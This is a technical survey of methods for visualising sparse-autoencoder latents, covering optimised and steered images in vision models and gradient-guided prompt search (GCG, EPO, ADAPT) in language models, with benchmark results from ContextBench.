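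For one latent in each layer, Gorton placed the optimised image and dataset examples next to those of the most similar neuron. In conv2d1, latent 196 responds to brightness gradients fairly consistently at all levels of activation. The neuron most involved in representing it is conv2d1/n/44, which earlier researchers had been unable to classify. The SAE split this neuron into detectors for brightness gradients at various orientations, detectors for colour contrast, and complex Gabor filters, which respond to fine stripes.

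A comparison in mixed3b shows a smaller gain, because the neuron hardly mixed unrelated subjects to begin with. Neuron 376 responds to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side. The SAE appears to split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same orientation, and these latents are more precise than the neuron.

The evidence on curves depends less on how people interpret images. Gorton repeated the earlier measurements with artificial curves, varying their orientation and radius and recording each response in standard deviations. Some latents closely matched the known curve-detecting neurons, and others responded to orientations that those neurons did not cover. This confirms the prediction about missing orientations, whether curve detectors are separate features or samples from one continuous family.

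One latent of the double-curve neuron, mixed3b/n/359, still responds to both orientations, and that latent's maximum activation falls as the sparsity penalty grows. An L1 penalty generally shrinks activations, so this fall would mean little by itself, but the maximum activations of the two single-curve latents rose across the same three SAEs. Shrinkage cannot explain that rise, which strengthens the case that the remaining double curve is a flaw in the SAE.

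Gorton describes the work as a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic test. Gorton thinks the examples represent a general trend, but the study does not try to establish this. The selection method also favours latents, because Gorton chose interpretable latents and then found the most similar neuron for each, whether or not that neuron was interpretable. Starting with the clearest neurons and finding their nearest latents might show a much smaller difference.

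These are also the layers where polysemantic neurons are least common. The cat-and-car neuron is in mixed4e, much deeper in the network. Gorton trained preliminary SAEs on mixed4e and on mixed5b, which is deeper still, but reports only how their latents are distributed across branches. Gorton does not test whether a latent in mixed4e gives an image of a cat face without any trace of a car.

Those later experiments also undermined the assumption about branches. Gorton trained an SAE on all the branches of mixed3b together and measured how much of each latent's positive weight fell on neurons in the 5 × 5 branch. The share ranged from almost nothing to about 80%, so no latent lay entirely within that branch. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the choice of branch suited them better than most features. Gorton maintains that the latents in the original comparison are still valid,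 but concludes that single-branch SAEs leave other features hidden in superposition across branches. An image optimised for a single-branch latent can only reflect what that branch contributes, so for a feature spread over several branches, it could look clean and still omit part of what the network represents.

### Images drawn by a generator

The 2017 method worked less well on larger networks, and some researchers turned to a stronger restriction called a generative prior. They searched over the inputs of an image generator instead of over pixels or waves. A milder restriction penalises image patches that differ from the most similar patches in the training photographs.

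Images optimised with a generative prior look realistic even for large classifiers. But Fel and colleagues point out that a viewer cannot tell which parts come from the network under study and which come from the generator. Suppose a latent responds only to spotted fur, and the generator has learned to draw whole animals. The optimised image might show a complete leopard because the generator cannot easily draw fur without a head and legs, and a viewer would name the latent after the leopard. Neither Flovik nor Gorton used a generative prior.

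### Fixing the strength of each wave

Fel and colleagues wanted to make clear images for large networks without a generator. They first examined why the weighted Fourier method fails on these networks. They used it on a vision transformer to make ten images for each of 1,000 ImageNet classes, then averaged the strength of each wave across the images. The images contained far more high-frequency energy than real photographs. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG, and they suspect that in very deep networks the extra weight on broad waves is too little to suppress the fine ones. Adding random transformations didn't solve the problem, although a dozen or more had been enough for VGG.

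Their method, magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), separates the two properties of each wave. The magnitude $r$ is the wave's strength, and the phase $\varphi$ determines where its light and dark stripes fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of natural images and searches only over the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi\ \mathbb{E}_\tau\!\left[f\!\left(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\right)\right], \qquad r = \text{average of } |\mathcal{F}(x)| \text{ over natural images}.$$

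In MACO, high-frequency noise cannot build up, because fine waves can never become stronger than they are in an average photograph. The search can still form shapes, since these depend on how the waves line up (their phase). Earlier experiments on human vision found that people recognise objects mainly from phase. MACO optimises half as many numbers as the ordinary Fourier method, needs no penalty weight, and uses only random crops and added noise as transformations.

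Fel and colleagues tested MACO on output units, each of which stands for one class. They gave 500 images optimised for a vision transformer to six other classifiers and recorded how often each named the right class. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 84% for MACO images and from 25% to 62% for images from the earlier Fourier method, and MACO scored higher on every classifier. MACO images also resembled real photographs of the class more closely by two other measures, and they helped people predict what activates a unit. Realistic pictures tend to score better on the classifier and resemblance tests, and the researchers acknowledge that a realistic picture need not explain the network. If a network has learned to rely on an unnatural pattern, an accurate visualisation may need waves of unnatural strength.

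Image clarity also trades off against activation. On FlexiViT, another vision transformer, a standard MACO image raised the class output to about 5.1. Removing the crops, the noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas raised the output to 11.7 but made the images look less like real photographs. A latent's activation on a readable image can therefore be well below the highest value the search could reach.

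This also complicates comparisons between types of network. Zhu and Cangelosi found that images for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 were more abstract and diffuse than those for convolutional networks, and they attribute this to the way transformers combine information from the whole image. Some of the diffuseness may also come from their use of a Fourier method without MACO's constraint, since Fel and colleagues found that such methods work poorly on transformers.

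MACO works on directions as well as single units. Fel and colleagues combined it with CRAFT, a method that breaks a network's activations down into a small set of non-negative directions. They published images for the most important directions in ResNet50, a convolutional classifier, for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their paper shows each image beside the patches of real photographs that most activate the same direction. Replacing CRAFT's directions with the encoder of an SAE would be a small change.

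### Latents shared by three vision models

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) took that step in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied the final layers of three vision transformers trained in different ways. The first, which they call ViT, is a standard ImageNet classifier. DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and SigLIP learned to match images with text, much like the better-known CLIP.

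The three models share one set of 6,144 SAE latents, but each model has its own encoder and decoder. Each training step encodes the activations of one randomly chosen model into latents, then uses those latents to reconstruct the activations of all three. This makes latent $k$ more likely to represent the same thing in each model.

The researchers could then optimise one image per model for the same latent. With $Z_k^{(i)}$ for the value of latent $k$ as computed from model $i$, each search maximises

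$$Z_k^{(i)}(x) - \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(x),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ stands for whatever discourages unnatural images. They used MACO, which does this through its fixed magnitudes. The published images show curves, crosses, grass texture, round objects, keypads and objects seen from above. For simpler patterns, DINOv2's images contain larger shapes than those of the other two models.

Optimised images can suggest influences on a latent that dataset examples do not. For one latent, heat maps on real photographs suggested a response to brown grass, but some of the optimised images also contained birds. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that animals influence the latent too. This is plausible, since birds and grass often appear together in photographs. But the optimisation may also have exploited a weak response to birds that matters little on ordinary images. They could check this by pasting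 birds onto photographs without grass and measuring the latent's activation.

Differences between the three images are also hard to interpret, because a shared latent may not mean the same thing in each model. Thasarathan and colleagues found that when one of the roughly 100 most important latents fired for one model, it fired for all three on the same input 50% to 80% of the time. The proportion declined for less important latents. If DINOv2 produces larger curves than SigLIP, the two models may represent curves differently, or the latent may have learned slightly different features for each. The images are selected examples with no matching set for neurons, so they show that the method works on latents in large transformers, but not that latents give clearer images than neurons.

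Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on DINOv2 and found that some latents fire everywhere in an image except on a particular object. They call these "Elsewhere" concepts and found that classification uses them. If such a latent fires only when the object is present, its optimised image would have to include the object. A viewer would then mistake a latent that is inactive on rabbits, for example, for a rabbit detector. A heat map of the latent's activations over the optimised image would reveal the mistake.

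### CLIP and the lack of optimised images

SigLIP is a close relative of CLIP, but a search of preprints found no images optimised for latents of CLIP itself. Researchers have mostly illustrated those latents with real images. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) compares the dataset images that most strongly activate neurons and latents. The images for a neuron mix several subjects, while those for a latent share a property such as blond hair, a land or water background, or the presence of written words. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) presents latents from CLIP, DINOv2 and an ordinary ViT, including detectors for ripples, hands and watermarks. It also shows the most active patches where these make a latent easier to interpret.

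A latent can be most active on one patch because of the content of other patches, since a transformer passes information between them. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) tests this on CLIP. It ranks patches using attribution, which traces an activation back to the parts of the image that produced it, and pastes only the highest-ranked patches onto a blank canvas. These patches restore much more of the latent's activation than the patches where the latent was most active. The resulting image is partway between a dataset example and an optimised image, since its patches are real but chosen for their effect on the latent.

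Images may also be harder to optimise for CLIP. *Readout Representation* (2025) tried to recover photographs from complete activation vectors, rather than single latents, using Deep Image Prior, which generates the image with an untrained convolutional network. With CLIP, the optimisation was unstable and often produced an image of one flat colour. However, this is only one method, and MACO produced recognisable images for SigLIP's latents, so training a network to match images with text is unlikely to be an obstacle in itself.

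### Pictures made by steering a generator

A picture made by raising the value of a latent inside an image-generating system can easily be mistaken for an optimised image. Researchers make such pictures to see how the latent changes the output. With CLIP, for example, they can take the vector that represents a template image, raise one latent, and pass the result to a generator that draws images from such vectors. If the new picture shows three objects where the template had one, the latent appears to stand for "three of something".

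Steering uses the latent's decoder direction, so the picture shows the latent's effect, which can differ from its trigger. For example, a latent might fire on the outline of a beak but cause the generator to draw an entire bird. Some latents have a recognisable trigger but almost no visible effect. In one 2024 experiment with CLIP vectors, latents for written text or compression artefacts left the template nearly unchanged, even at 7.5 times their highest natural activation.

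Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, examine triggers and effects together in diffusion transformers, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. They find triggers by collecting, for each latent, the 64 image patches that activate it most, each from a different generated image. A separate model represents both patches and text as vectors, which lets the researchers retrieve the latent whose patches best match a phrase such as "red dress". They then add that latent's decoder direction to the generator's activations at every step:

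$$h' = h + M\,\rho\,R\,\hat u.$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector for one position in the image, $\hat u$ is the decoder direction scaled to length one, $R$ is the typical size of the activations at that step, and $\rho$ is the strength the researcher chooses. The mask $M$ is 1 inside the region to change and 0 elsewhere.

Choosing latents by their triggers often worked. Across 1,000 test cases, the best retrieved latents achieved up to 86% of the improvement from a direction based on the generator's activations for the desired image. That figure uses the most successful strength $\rho$ for each case, so a user who had to choose $\rho$ in advance should expect less. Retrieval could also pick the wrong latent. For "red dress", a direct search picked one that mostly responded to dresses, and the researchers had to subtract the text vector for "dress" to find one for the colour.

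Stronger steering did not always show the effect more clearly. In one example, doubling $\rho$ from 0.15 to 0.30 brought the masked region no closer to the description but nearly doubled the change outside it. Someone interpreting the latent from the stronger picture could mistake these side effects for part of its meaning. For CLIP latents, one can compare effect and trigger directly by running the steered picture back through CLIP and the encoder, without steering, and measuring whether the latent fires.

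## How prompt search finds text that activates a latent

Prompt searches swap whole tokens, because gradient steps on embeddings rarely lead to real text. The searches differ mainly in how they choose which replacements to try and which resulting prompts to keep.

### Why gradient ascent fails on text

A pixel can fade from green to red through intermediate colours, but as Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, point out, nothing lies between the words "green" and "red". They tried to get round this with BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, by giving it a mixture of tokens at each position. The weight of token $v$ in the mixture was

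$$p_v = \frac{e^{s_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{s_u/T}},$$

where $s_v$ is a score that gradient ascent can adjust and $T$ is a temperature that falls during the search. At $T = 1$, two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 have weights of 0.73 and 0.27. At $T = 0.1$, the higher-scoring token has more than 99.99% of the weight, so the mixture has almost become a single token.

The Gumbel-Softmax trick had worked on smaller models. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, used it to produce short phrases that activated neurons more strongly than phrases found by a simple corpus search. Bäuerle and Wexler found it unreliable on BERT. They started each search from one of the ten corpus sentences that most activated a neuron. One run raised the activation from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but others never regained their starting activation. Some searches failed even when they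 could change only one word.

Bäuerle and Wexler found two likely causes. The best single token for the neuron in one sentence was "hands", but the mixture gave it very little weight while the temperature was high. As the temperature fell, the search could no longer switch back to "hands" and was left with the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron much. Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but only weakly to the tokens with the most similar embeddings, so a search could get close to "for" without activation rising.

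The same method worked fairly well for recovering a sentence from the activations of an entire layer, especially an early one, so the approach itself is sound. The search probably has a useful gradient to follow from almost any sentence when it targets a whole layer, but very little when it targets a single specialised neuron. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* also succeeded with gradient descent on a mixture of tokens, but on the smaller problem of finding a one-token label for a feature, such as animals or numbers, rather than a prompt that activates it.

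SAE latents are often even more specialised than neurons. In Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for the language model Gemma 2, Graham and colleagues classed a latent as low-density if it fired on fewer than one token in 1,000, and discarded latents that fired on fewer than one in 100,000. Cardoso and colleagues describe some of these searches as very difficult because only one token in the vocabulary may activate the latent. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts.

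### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), introduced in 2023, uses the gradient to pick promising token swaps and then tests them on the model. A language model normally looks up each token's embedding in a table, which gives no gradient for the choice of token. Multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the token's position and zeros elsewhere, gives the same embedding and has a gradient with respect to that vector.

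Write $w_v$ for the embedding of token $v$, and $g_p$ for the gradient of the activation with respect to the embedding at position $p$. Replacing token $u$ with token $v$ at that position should then change the activation by about

$$(w_v - w_u) \cdot g_p.$$

One backward pass through the model gives $g_p$ for every position, and therefore an estimate for every possible swap. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 500,000 swaps, and testing them all would take 500,000 forward passes. Each round of GCG tests only a few:

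1. Compute the estimates for the current prompt.
2. Shortlist the $k$ tokens with the best estimates at each position.
3. Create a batch of candidates, each with one randomly chosen position changed to a random token from its shortlist.
4. Run the candidates through the model and keep the one with the highest activation.

In their tests, Cardoso and colleagues used shortlists of 512 tokens, batches of 32 candidates and 50 rounds. They ran six prompts side by side and reported the highest activation that any prompt reached.

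*GlitchMiner* (2024) traces the estimate back to an earlier method, HotFlip, which swapped in the token with the best gradient. GCG tests a batch because the best estimate is often wrong. The formula assumes that the activation changes at a constant rate from one embedding to the other. This approximation is most accurate close to the starting point, but the embeddings of two tokens can be far apart.

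GCG does nothing to keep the text readable. According to Cardoso and colleagues, it usually produces gibberish that mixes languages, scripts, punctuation and word fragments.

### Beam search

Beam search builds a prompt from left to right without using gradients. It keeps a set of partial prompts, called the beam, and extends each one with several likely next tokens sampled from the language model's predictions. It then keeps the extended prompts that activate the latent most and repeats the process. Cardoso and colleagues tested a version called BEAST with a beam of 128 prompts and 32 extensions of each, which gives up to 4,096 candidates for every token added.

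Each round takes little compute, because the forward pass that measures the latent also produces the next-token predictions. The text tends to stay closer to ordinary language, since every token was fairly likely to follow those before it.

Plain beam search can't change an earlier token, and it may never try a token to which the model assigns a very low probability, even if the latent won't activate without it. GCG can put any token in any position. Cardoso and colleagues found that the two methods tended to fail on different latents, so they later combined the two.

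### Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar developed Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO) to find prompts that activate a unit and still read like text. They added a fluency term to the activation $f(t)$ of a prompt $t$ with $n$ tokens:

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} H\big(m(t_{\le i}),\, t_{i+1}\big).$$

Here $m(t_{\le i})$ is the language model's predictions after reading the first $i$ tokens, and $H$ is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual next token. The sum divided by $n$ is the prompt's mean cross-entropy. Thompson and colleagues measured an average of 3.7 for 12-token passages from the Pile, a large collection of text. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 40 per token. They considered anything below 6 within the range of ordinary text.

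The weight $\lambda$ sets how much activation the search will give up for fluency, and no single value suits every unit. Two of the neurons they studied illustrate this:

| Neuron | Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 17, neuron 3 | Fluent | 2.84 | 4.19 |
| Layer 17, neuron 3 | Gibberish | 3.54 | 8.19 |
| Layer 2, neuron 0 | Fluent | 2.59 | 4.40 |
| Layer 2, neuron 0 | Gibberish | 6.71 | 11.96 |

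At $\lambda = 0.3$, the fluent prompt scores higher for the layer 17 neuron (1.58 against 1.08), but the gibberish scores higher for the layer 2 neuron (3.12 against 1.27).

EPO therefore searches with several values of $\lambda$ at once. It keeps a population of $M$ prompts, one for each value. Together they approximate the Pareto frontier, the set of prompts for which no other prompt is both more active and more fluent. The person interpreting the unit can then choose from the whole range after the search is over. A run has these steps:

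1. Start with $M$ prompts, either random or supplied by the user.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of $L_\lambda$ with respect to its one-hot vectors and shortlist the best $k$ tokens at each position.
3. Make $r$ copies of each prompt, with one token swapped in each copy.
4. For each of the $M$ values of $\lambda$, keep the copy with the highest $L_\lambda$, then return to step 2.

One copy can fill several places in the population, and Thompson and colleagues got substantially worse results when they did not allow this. With $M = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, EPO is the same as GCG.

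Every 30 rounds, EPO restarts by picking a random $\lambda$ from a middle range, keeping the best prompt for that value and discarding the others. The population is much worse at first, but within ten rounds it is usually substantially better than before the restart. Thompson and colleagues ran 300 rounds with eight values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10 and 32 copies of each prompt. A run therefore had 76,800 candidates and took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

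The value of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the activations, so a latent with activations ten times as large needs a $\lambda$ ten times as large for the same trade-off. Thompson and colleagues chose their range for targets on about the same scale as cross-entropy, whereas Shabalin and colleagues used penalties from 1 to 20 for latents in Gemma.

A search can also exploit the fluency term. Shabalin and colleagues found that Gemma gave high probabilities to odd fragments such as "increa", "secon" and "maneu" as the first token when nothing came before the prompt. Starting with one of these fragments improved a prompt's fluency score, so many optimised prompts began with one. The researchers fixed this by placing the standard opening of a chat message before each prompt.

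### Two rounds of token swaps

In this invented example, a latent responds to beekeeping and each word is one token. Activations are values before the threshold, so they can be negative. The search starts with "She opened the old box", which has an activation of −0.5 and a cross-entropy of 3.9. The first round tests four swaps.

| Candidate | Estimated change | Actual change | Activation | Cross-entropy |
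|---|---|---|---|---|
| She opened the old honey | +1.6 | +1.7 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| She nectar the old box | +1.4 | +0.7 | 0.2 | 8.0 |
| She opened the bee box | +1.1 | +2.0 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| She opened the old hive | +0.9 | +3.5 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

"Hive" has the lowest estimate of the four but increases the activation most. HotFlip would have swapped in "honey" without testing the others. The prompt with "hive" is also the most fluent candidate, so EPO keeps it for every value of $\lambda$.

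The second round starts from that prompt, and this time the values of $\lambda$ lead to different choices. The last three columns show $L_\lambda$, with the highest in bold.

| Candidate | Activation | Cross-entropy | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She beeswax the old hive | 5.5 | 7.5 | **5.5** | 1.75 | −32.0 |
| She opened the bee hive | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.5 | **2.2** | −18.5 |
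| She opened the wooden hive | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 | **−16.8** |

GCG would keep only the prompt with "beeswax", while EPO keeps all three. A reader would probably guess the subject from the words the prompts share.

Both methods could still miss a better prompt. Suppose "She opened the queen excluder" has an activation of 7.0 and a cross-entropy of 4.8 (a queen excluder is a grid that confines the queen to part of a hive). Reaching it from "the old hive" takes two swaps. One swap gives either "the queen hive", with an activation of 2.8 and a cross-entropy of 5.6, or "the old excluder", with 0.6 and 7.1. Both activate the latent less and are less fluent than the original prompt, so a search that changes one token at a time would be unlikely to keep either. Thompson and colleagues describe the same problem with single words that the model splits into two tokens.

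### The first results, on neurons

Thompson and colleagues tested EPO on neurons in Pythia-12B and looked most closely at one that responds to phrases such as "for example". They found that it also responds to the Spanish word "ejemplo" and to misspellings such as "exmaple". Few corpora would contain these often enough for a scan to find them.

Almost every prompt that activated this neuron above 5 contained a phrase of this kind, but many other kinds of text also activated it below 5. A search for the maximum misses this mixture, so consistent optimised prompts are not enough to show that a neuron or latent is monosemantic.

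For neuron 1000 in layer 3, even the prompts that activated it most strongly contained a mix of component words ("modules", "subsystem"), numbered list items and the word "depending". Thompson and colleagues couldn't work out what the neuron did.

They also ran EPO once on each of six neurons not selected for interpretability. For the layer 17 neuron, EPO produced the prompt "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or". This is close to ordinary English, but we can't tell from it whether the neuron responds to theatre, television or the word "or".

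Thompson and colleagues tested which tokens matter by trying 32 replacements for each one and recording the activation each time. If even the best replacement lowers the activation sharply, the activation depends on that exact token. If only some replacements lower it, several different tokens can work in that position. The test showed that the layer 2 neuron depended mainly on tokens near the end of the prompt, while the layer 17 neuron depended more on earlier ones. The same test would work on prompts optimised for latents.

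Results varied between runs. In 60 runs on the "for example" neuron, started from different random prompts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. With cross-entropy limited to 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. A researcher who had made only one of the weaker runs might have missed the phrases.

### Changing several tokens at once

Shabalin and colleagues changed how EPO creates candidates when they applied it to latents. Their version picks replacements that are likely in that position according to the language model, usually from the gradient's shortlist but 20% of the time without it. For a 20-token prompt, it also changes an average of 1.5 further tokens in each candidate, and it sometimes moves a token to another position. In the beekeeping example, this search could change "old" and "hive" together, but only if it happened to pick the right pair.

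Graham and colleagues use other models to propose larger changes. In EPO-Assist, every 50 rounds they give GPT-4o the current prompts, ranked by activation, and ask for grammatical paraphrases of the strongest prompts, at least one close imitation of the top prompt, and other prompts based on different guesses about what activates the latent. GPT-4o receives no description of the latent, so its guesses depend on what EPO has already found. Its suggestions then join the population, and EPO keeps refining them.

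This could solve the problem of the queen excluder, because a model given strongest prompts that contain "bee" and "hive" might suggest other beekeeping terms. It could also narrow the search too early if all the suggestions follow a wrong guess that fits the first few prompts.

The choice of helper also affects the text the search produces. On a related task, where the search edited a sentence to change the model's next word, GPT-4o-mini wrote more fluent text than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o stayed closer to the prompts EPO had found.

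Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting keeps part of the prompt and rewrites the rest. It freezes the quarter of the tokens on which the latent is most active, then freezes each remaining token with a probability of 25%, which helps preserve the sentence's structure. LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps using the text on both sides, replaces the others. Graham and colleagues used 36-token prompts, so about 20 tokens change at once.

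As with image patches, however, the token a latent fires on isn't always the one that causes it to fire. A latent might be active on "frame" only because "hive" appeared earlier in the sentence. EPO-Inpainting would freeze "frame" and could overwrite "hive". The search would probably discard that rewrite because of its low activation, but it would have wasted the attempt. Freezing the tokens whose replacement lowers the activation most would avoid this, but would require more forward passes.

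Graham and colleagues ran EPO for 150 rounds from each of three random passages of web text. Each round took about one second, so a run took a little over two and a half minutes. Up to three calls to GPT-4o added about 20 seconds to a run, and LLaDA added about five seconds. In their tests, both variants reached higher activations than standard EPO on most latents.

### ADAPT

The prompts in EPO's population can become very similar. For the layer 17 neuron, most of the prompts it returned were variations on one sentence about a hit on TV, with "Theatre", "Museum" or "Underground" as the first word. Cardoso and colleagues attribute this to EPO choosing from all candidates together, which lets the descendants of one successful prompt replace the others. Their method, ADAPT, keeps several independent groups of prompts and combines beam search with token swaps.

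ADAPT first runs three separate beam searches, each with a beam of 30 prompts. These searches can insert tokens in the middle of a prompt as well as add them at the end. The best prompts found at any point in each search become the starting members of three groups.

The main stage has 25 rounds. In each round, ADAPT creates candidates with either GCG's gradient swaps or likelihood swaps, with equal probability. Likelihood swaps take replacements from the language model's predictions. They need less compute because they don't require a backward pass, so ADAPT keeps 20 prompts when the next round will use them and 10 when it will use gradient swaps.

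Each group is guaranteed two places for its best prompts. The remaining places go to the candidates that improve most on their group's previous best, and no group can take more than twice its equal share of these places. This keeps weaker groups in the search long enough to find better prompts. The groups also provide separate examples of what activates the latent. If three groups with different starting tokens all produce prompts about beekeeping, that is better evidence that the latent responds to beekeeping than ten versions of one sentence would be.

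ADAPT applies its fluency penalty late. The weight of the penalty in round $t$ is

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(t - t_{\text{mid}})}},$$

where $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the round in which it rises fastest and $s$ sets how steep the rise is. Cardoso and colleagues set $\lambda_{\max}$ to 3. If $t_{\text{mid}}$ were 15 and $s$ were 0.5, the weight would be about 0.02 in round 5, 1.5 in round 15 and almost 3 in round 25. The search can therefore pass through unreadable prompts early on, if they lead to something that activates the latent.

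Users can also set a cross-entropy threshold $\tau$, so that only text less fluent than the threshold incurs a penalty. Each candidate then has the score

$$f(t) - \lambda_t \max(0,\ \mathrm{CE}(t) - \tau),$$

where $\mathrm{CE}(t)$ is its mean cross-entropy. The published pseudocode uses this score to decide which prompts survive, but returns the survivor with the highest activation, whatever its fluency.

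ADAPT reached higher activations than GCG on 70% of 486 latents. That comparison tests the method as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the beam searches, mixed swaps and groups each contribute.

### How reliable the gradient is

Cardoso and colleagues also tested the gradient estimate directly. They returned to saved GCG runs on 50 latents and generated 64 new swaps at a time from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates. The swaps that raised the activation were spread almost evenly over the ranks, whereas an accurate estimate would have placed most of them near the top. The top ranks still accounted for a disproportionate share of the total increase, because a few of their swaps worked extremely well.

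However, this test covers only the shortlist of 1,024 tokens, which is the top 0.4% of Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000. When Cardoso and colleagues picked tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, better-ranked tokens did produce more improvements. The gradient seems much more useful for narrowing down the vocabulary than for ordering the tokens that remain.

GCG also misses some good swaps. Many of the likelihood swaps that raised the activation had very good gradient ranks, but another cluster, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, had some of the worst. GCG would almost never try these, which supports ADAPT's use of both kinds of swap.

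To improve the estimate, *GlitchMiner* tests only tokens with embeddings close to the current one, where the approximation is most accurate. This would be risky for a narrow latent, because its trigger may be far from any token in the starting prompt. Bäuerle and Wexler's neuron for the word "for" barely responded even to that word's nearest neighbours. Thompson and colleagues suggest averaging the gradient over several similar prompts, but did not test this.

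GCG picks positions and tokens at random, so runs from the same starting prompt can reach very different final activations. Cardoso and colleagues ran it three times from each of two prompts on 50 latents, most of them difficult. The median gap between the highest and lowest final activations from the same prompt was 20% of the latent's activation on its strongest dataset example.

The starting prompt also made a modest difference. Starting from a text written by a language model led to a higher activation than starting from a string of random tokens in 62% of comparisons. The researchers chose these two prompts because they had performed best and worst in the main experiment, so the typical difference between starting prompts is probably smaller.

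*Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* reports that starting EPO from a short phrase related to the target produces prompts that are more fluent and nearly as effective. Researchers studying a new latent often don't know what it responds to, so they may have no such phrase to start from. In that case, several independent runs are safer than one, because a single weak result may only mean that the search got stuck.

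## What prompt search has shown about language model latents

Thompson and colleagues tried EPO on neurons, output tokens and random directions, but not on latents, which they called a very valuable next target. Other researchers have since run prompt searches on several hundred latents, mostly in Google's Gemma models.

### The first trials

Shabalin and colleagues (2024) started with an arbitrarily chosen latent in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The latent seemed to respond to text about legalisation. On the first run, EPO found a mostly readable prompt that activated it more strongly than anything in about three million tokens of text.

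Cardoso and colleagues then tried Gemma latents that had looked interesting in their earlier work, and most of the optimised prompts matched what the dataset examples had suggested. One latent seemed to respond to statements that something is prohibited, but its optimised prompts were mostly about meetings, so they decided their first interpretation was probably wrong. They could have tested this by measuring the latent's activation on ordinary sentences about prohibitions and meetings. They describe the prompts from these trials as moderately interpretable.

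Graham and colleagues claim that ContextBench (2025) was the first application of such techniques to SAE latents in language models. This is wrong, because the 2024 trials used the same technique on the same kind of target. Confirm Labs, which developed EPO, had also published an example on latents by then. Graham and colleagues' claim to have built the first benchmark for the task is more plausible, since the earlier trials relied on the researchers' own reading of the prompts.

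### Fluent prompts against dataset examples

ContextBench's SAE task has 205 latents, which Graham and colleagues selected by hand from the middle and later layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked each latent low, medium or high on three properties:

- **Density:** how large a share of tokens activates the latent.
- **Vocabulary diversity:** how varied those tokens are, from a single word to many related ideas.
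- **Locality:** whether the latent fires sharply on one token or across a whole paragraph.

A latent for semicolons, for example, has low diversity, while one for German text has high diversity and fires over long stretches. The three properties give 27 combinations, and the researchers found at least two latents for each.

Only prompts with a mean cross-entropy between 3 and 9 counted, a range chosen to match human writing. The lower limit excludes very predictable text, which is often one word repeated. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4o each latent's strongest dataset examples and its description from Neuronpedia, and asked for one or two sentences that would activate the latent strongly.

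The activation ratio is a latent's activation on a prompt divided by its highest activation on any dataset example. The averages below include every prompt within the fluency range.

| Method | Beats the dataset examples on | Latents with a prompt in range | Average activation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 95.1% | 101 | 3.11 |
| EPO-Assist | 94.9% | 101 | 3.56 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 96.9% | 101 | 3.79 |
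| GCG | 68.8% | 80 | 2.11 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 75 | 0.45 |

These results probably cover only half the benchmark. According to an appendix that repeats the win rates, they come from the 102 Gemma latents, so they provide little evidence about Llama. The appendix gives EPO's win rate as 95.9%. That figure is more likely to be right, because the dataset examples win on 4.1% of latents in both versions, and the two add up to 100%.

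The average ratios are less reliable than the win rates. No dataset example should have a ratio above 1, but one had a ratio of 35.4, so the stored maximum for that latent can't match the activation the researchers measured. The mismatch doesn't affect the win rates, which compare two activations of the same latent.

GPT-4o got no feedback on how strongly its sentences activated the latent, so it could not improve them. The fluency range also excluded 57% of its outputs, perhaps because competent prose is often more predictable than the lower limit allows. But even with those outputs included, its average ratio was only 0.68. GPT-4o usually wrote text that activated the latent less than the real examples it was given to imitate. Newer models might do better with the same material.

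EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting both improved modestly on plain EPO. EPO-Assist, which uses GPT-4o's suggestions within the search, beat plain EPO on 57% of latents (95% confidence interval 47% to 66%) and lost on 38%. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60%.

### Which latents gain most

Vocabulary diversity made the largest difference. All three versions of EPO reached higher ratios on latents with varied triggers, while GPT-4o and the dataset examples stayed about the same. For latents that respond to a single word and fire on a single token, the best method averaged 1.7 to 2.1 times the strongest dataset example, depending on density. For latents with varied triggers that fire over several tokens, it averaged 3.7 to 8.2 times.

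For a latent that responds to one word, the strongest dataset example already contains the word, so a search can only improve the surrounding text. For a latent with many triggers, a search can combine several in one prompt, as EPO did with phrases such as "i.e." and "for example" for a Pythia neuron. If this explains the pattern, the highest ratios may come from the prompts that least resemble ordinary text. The figures for individual combinations are rough, since 13 of the 27 contain only two Gemma latents.

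### When the stored examples or description misled

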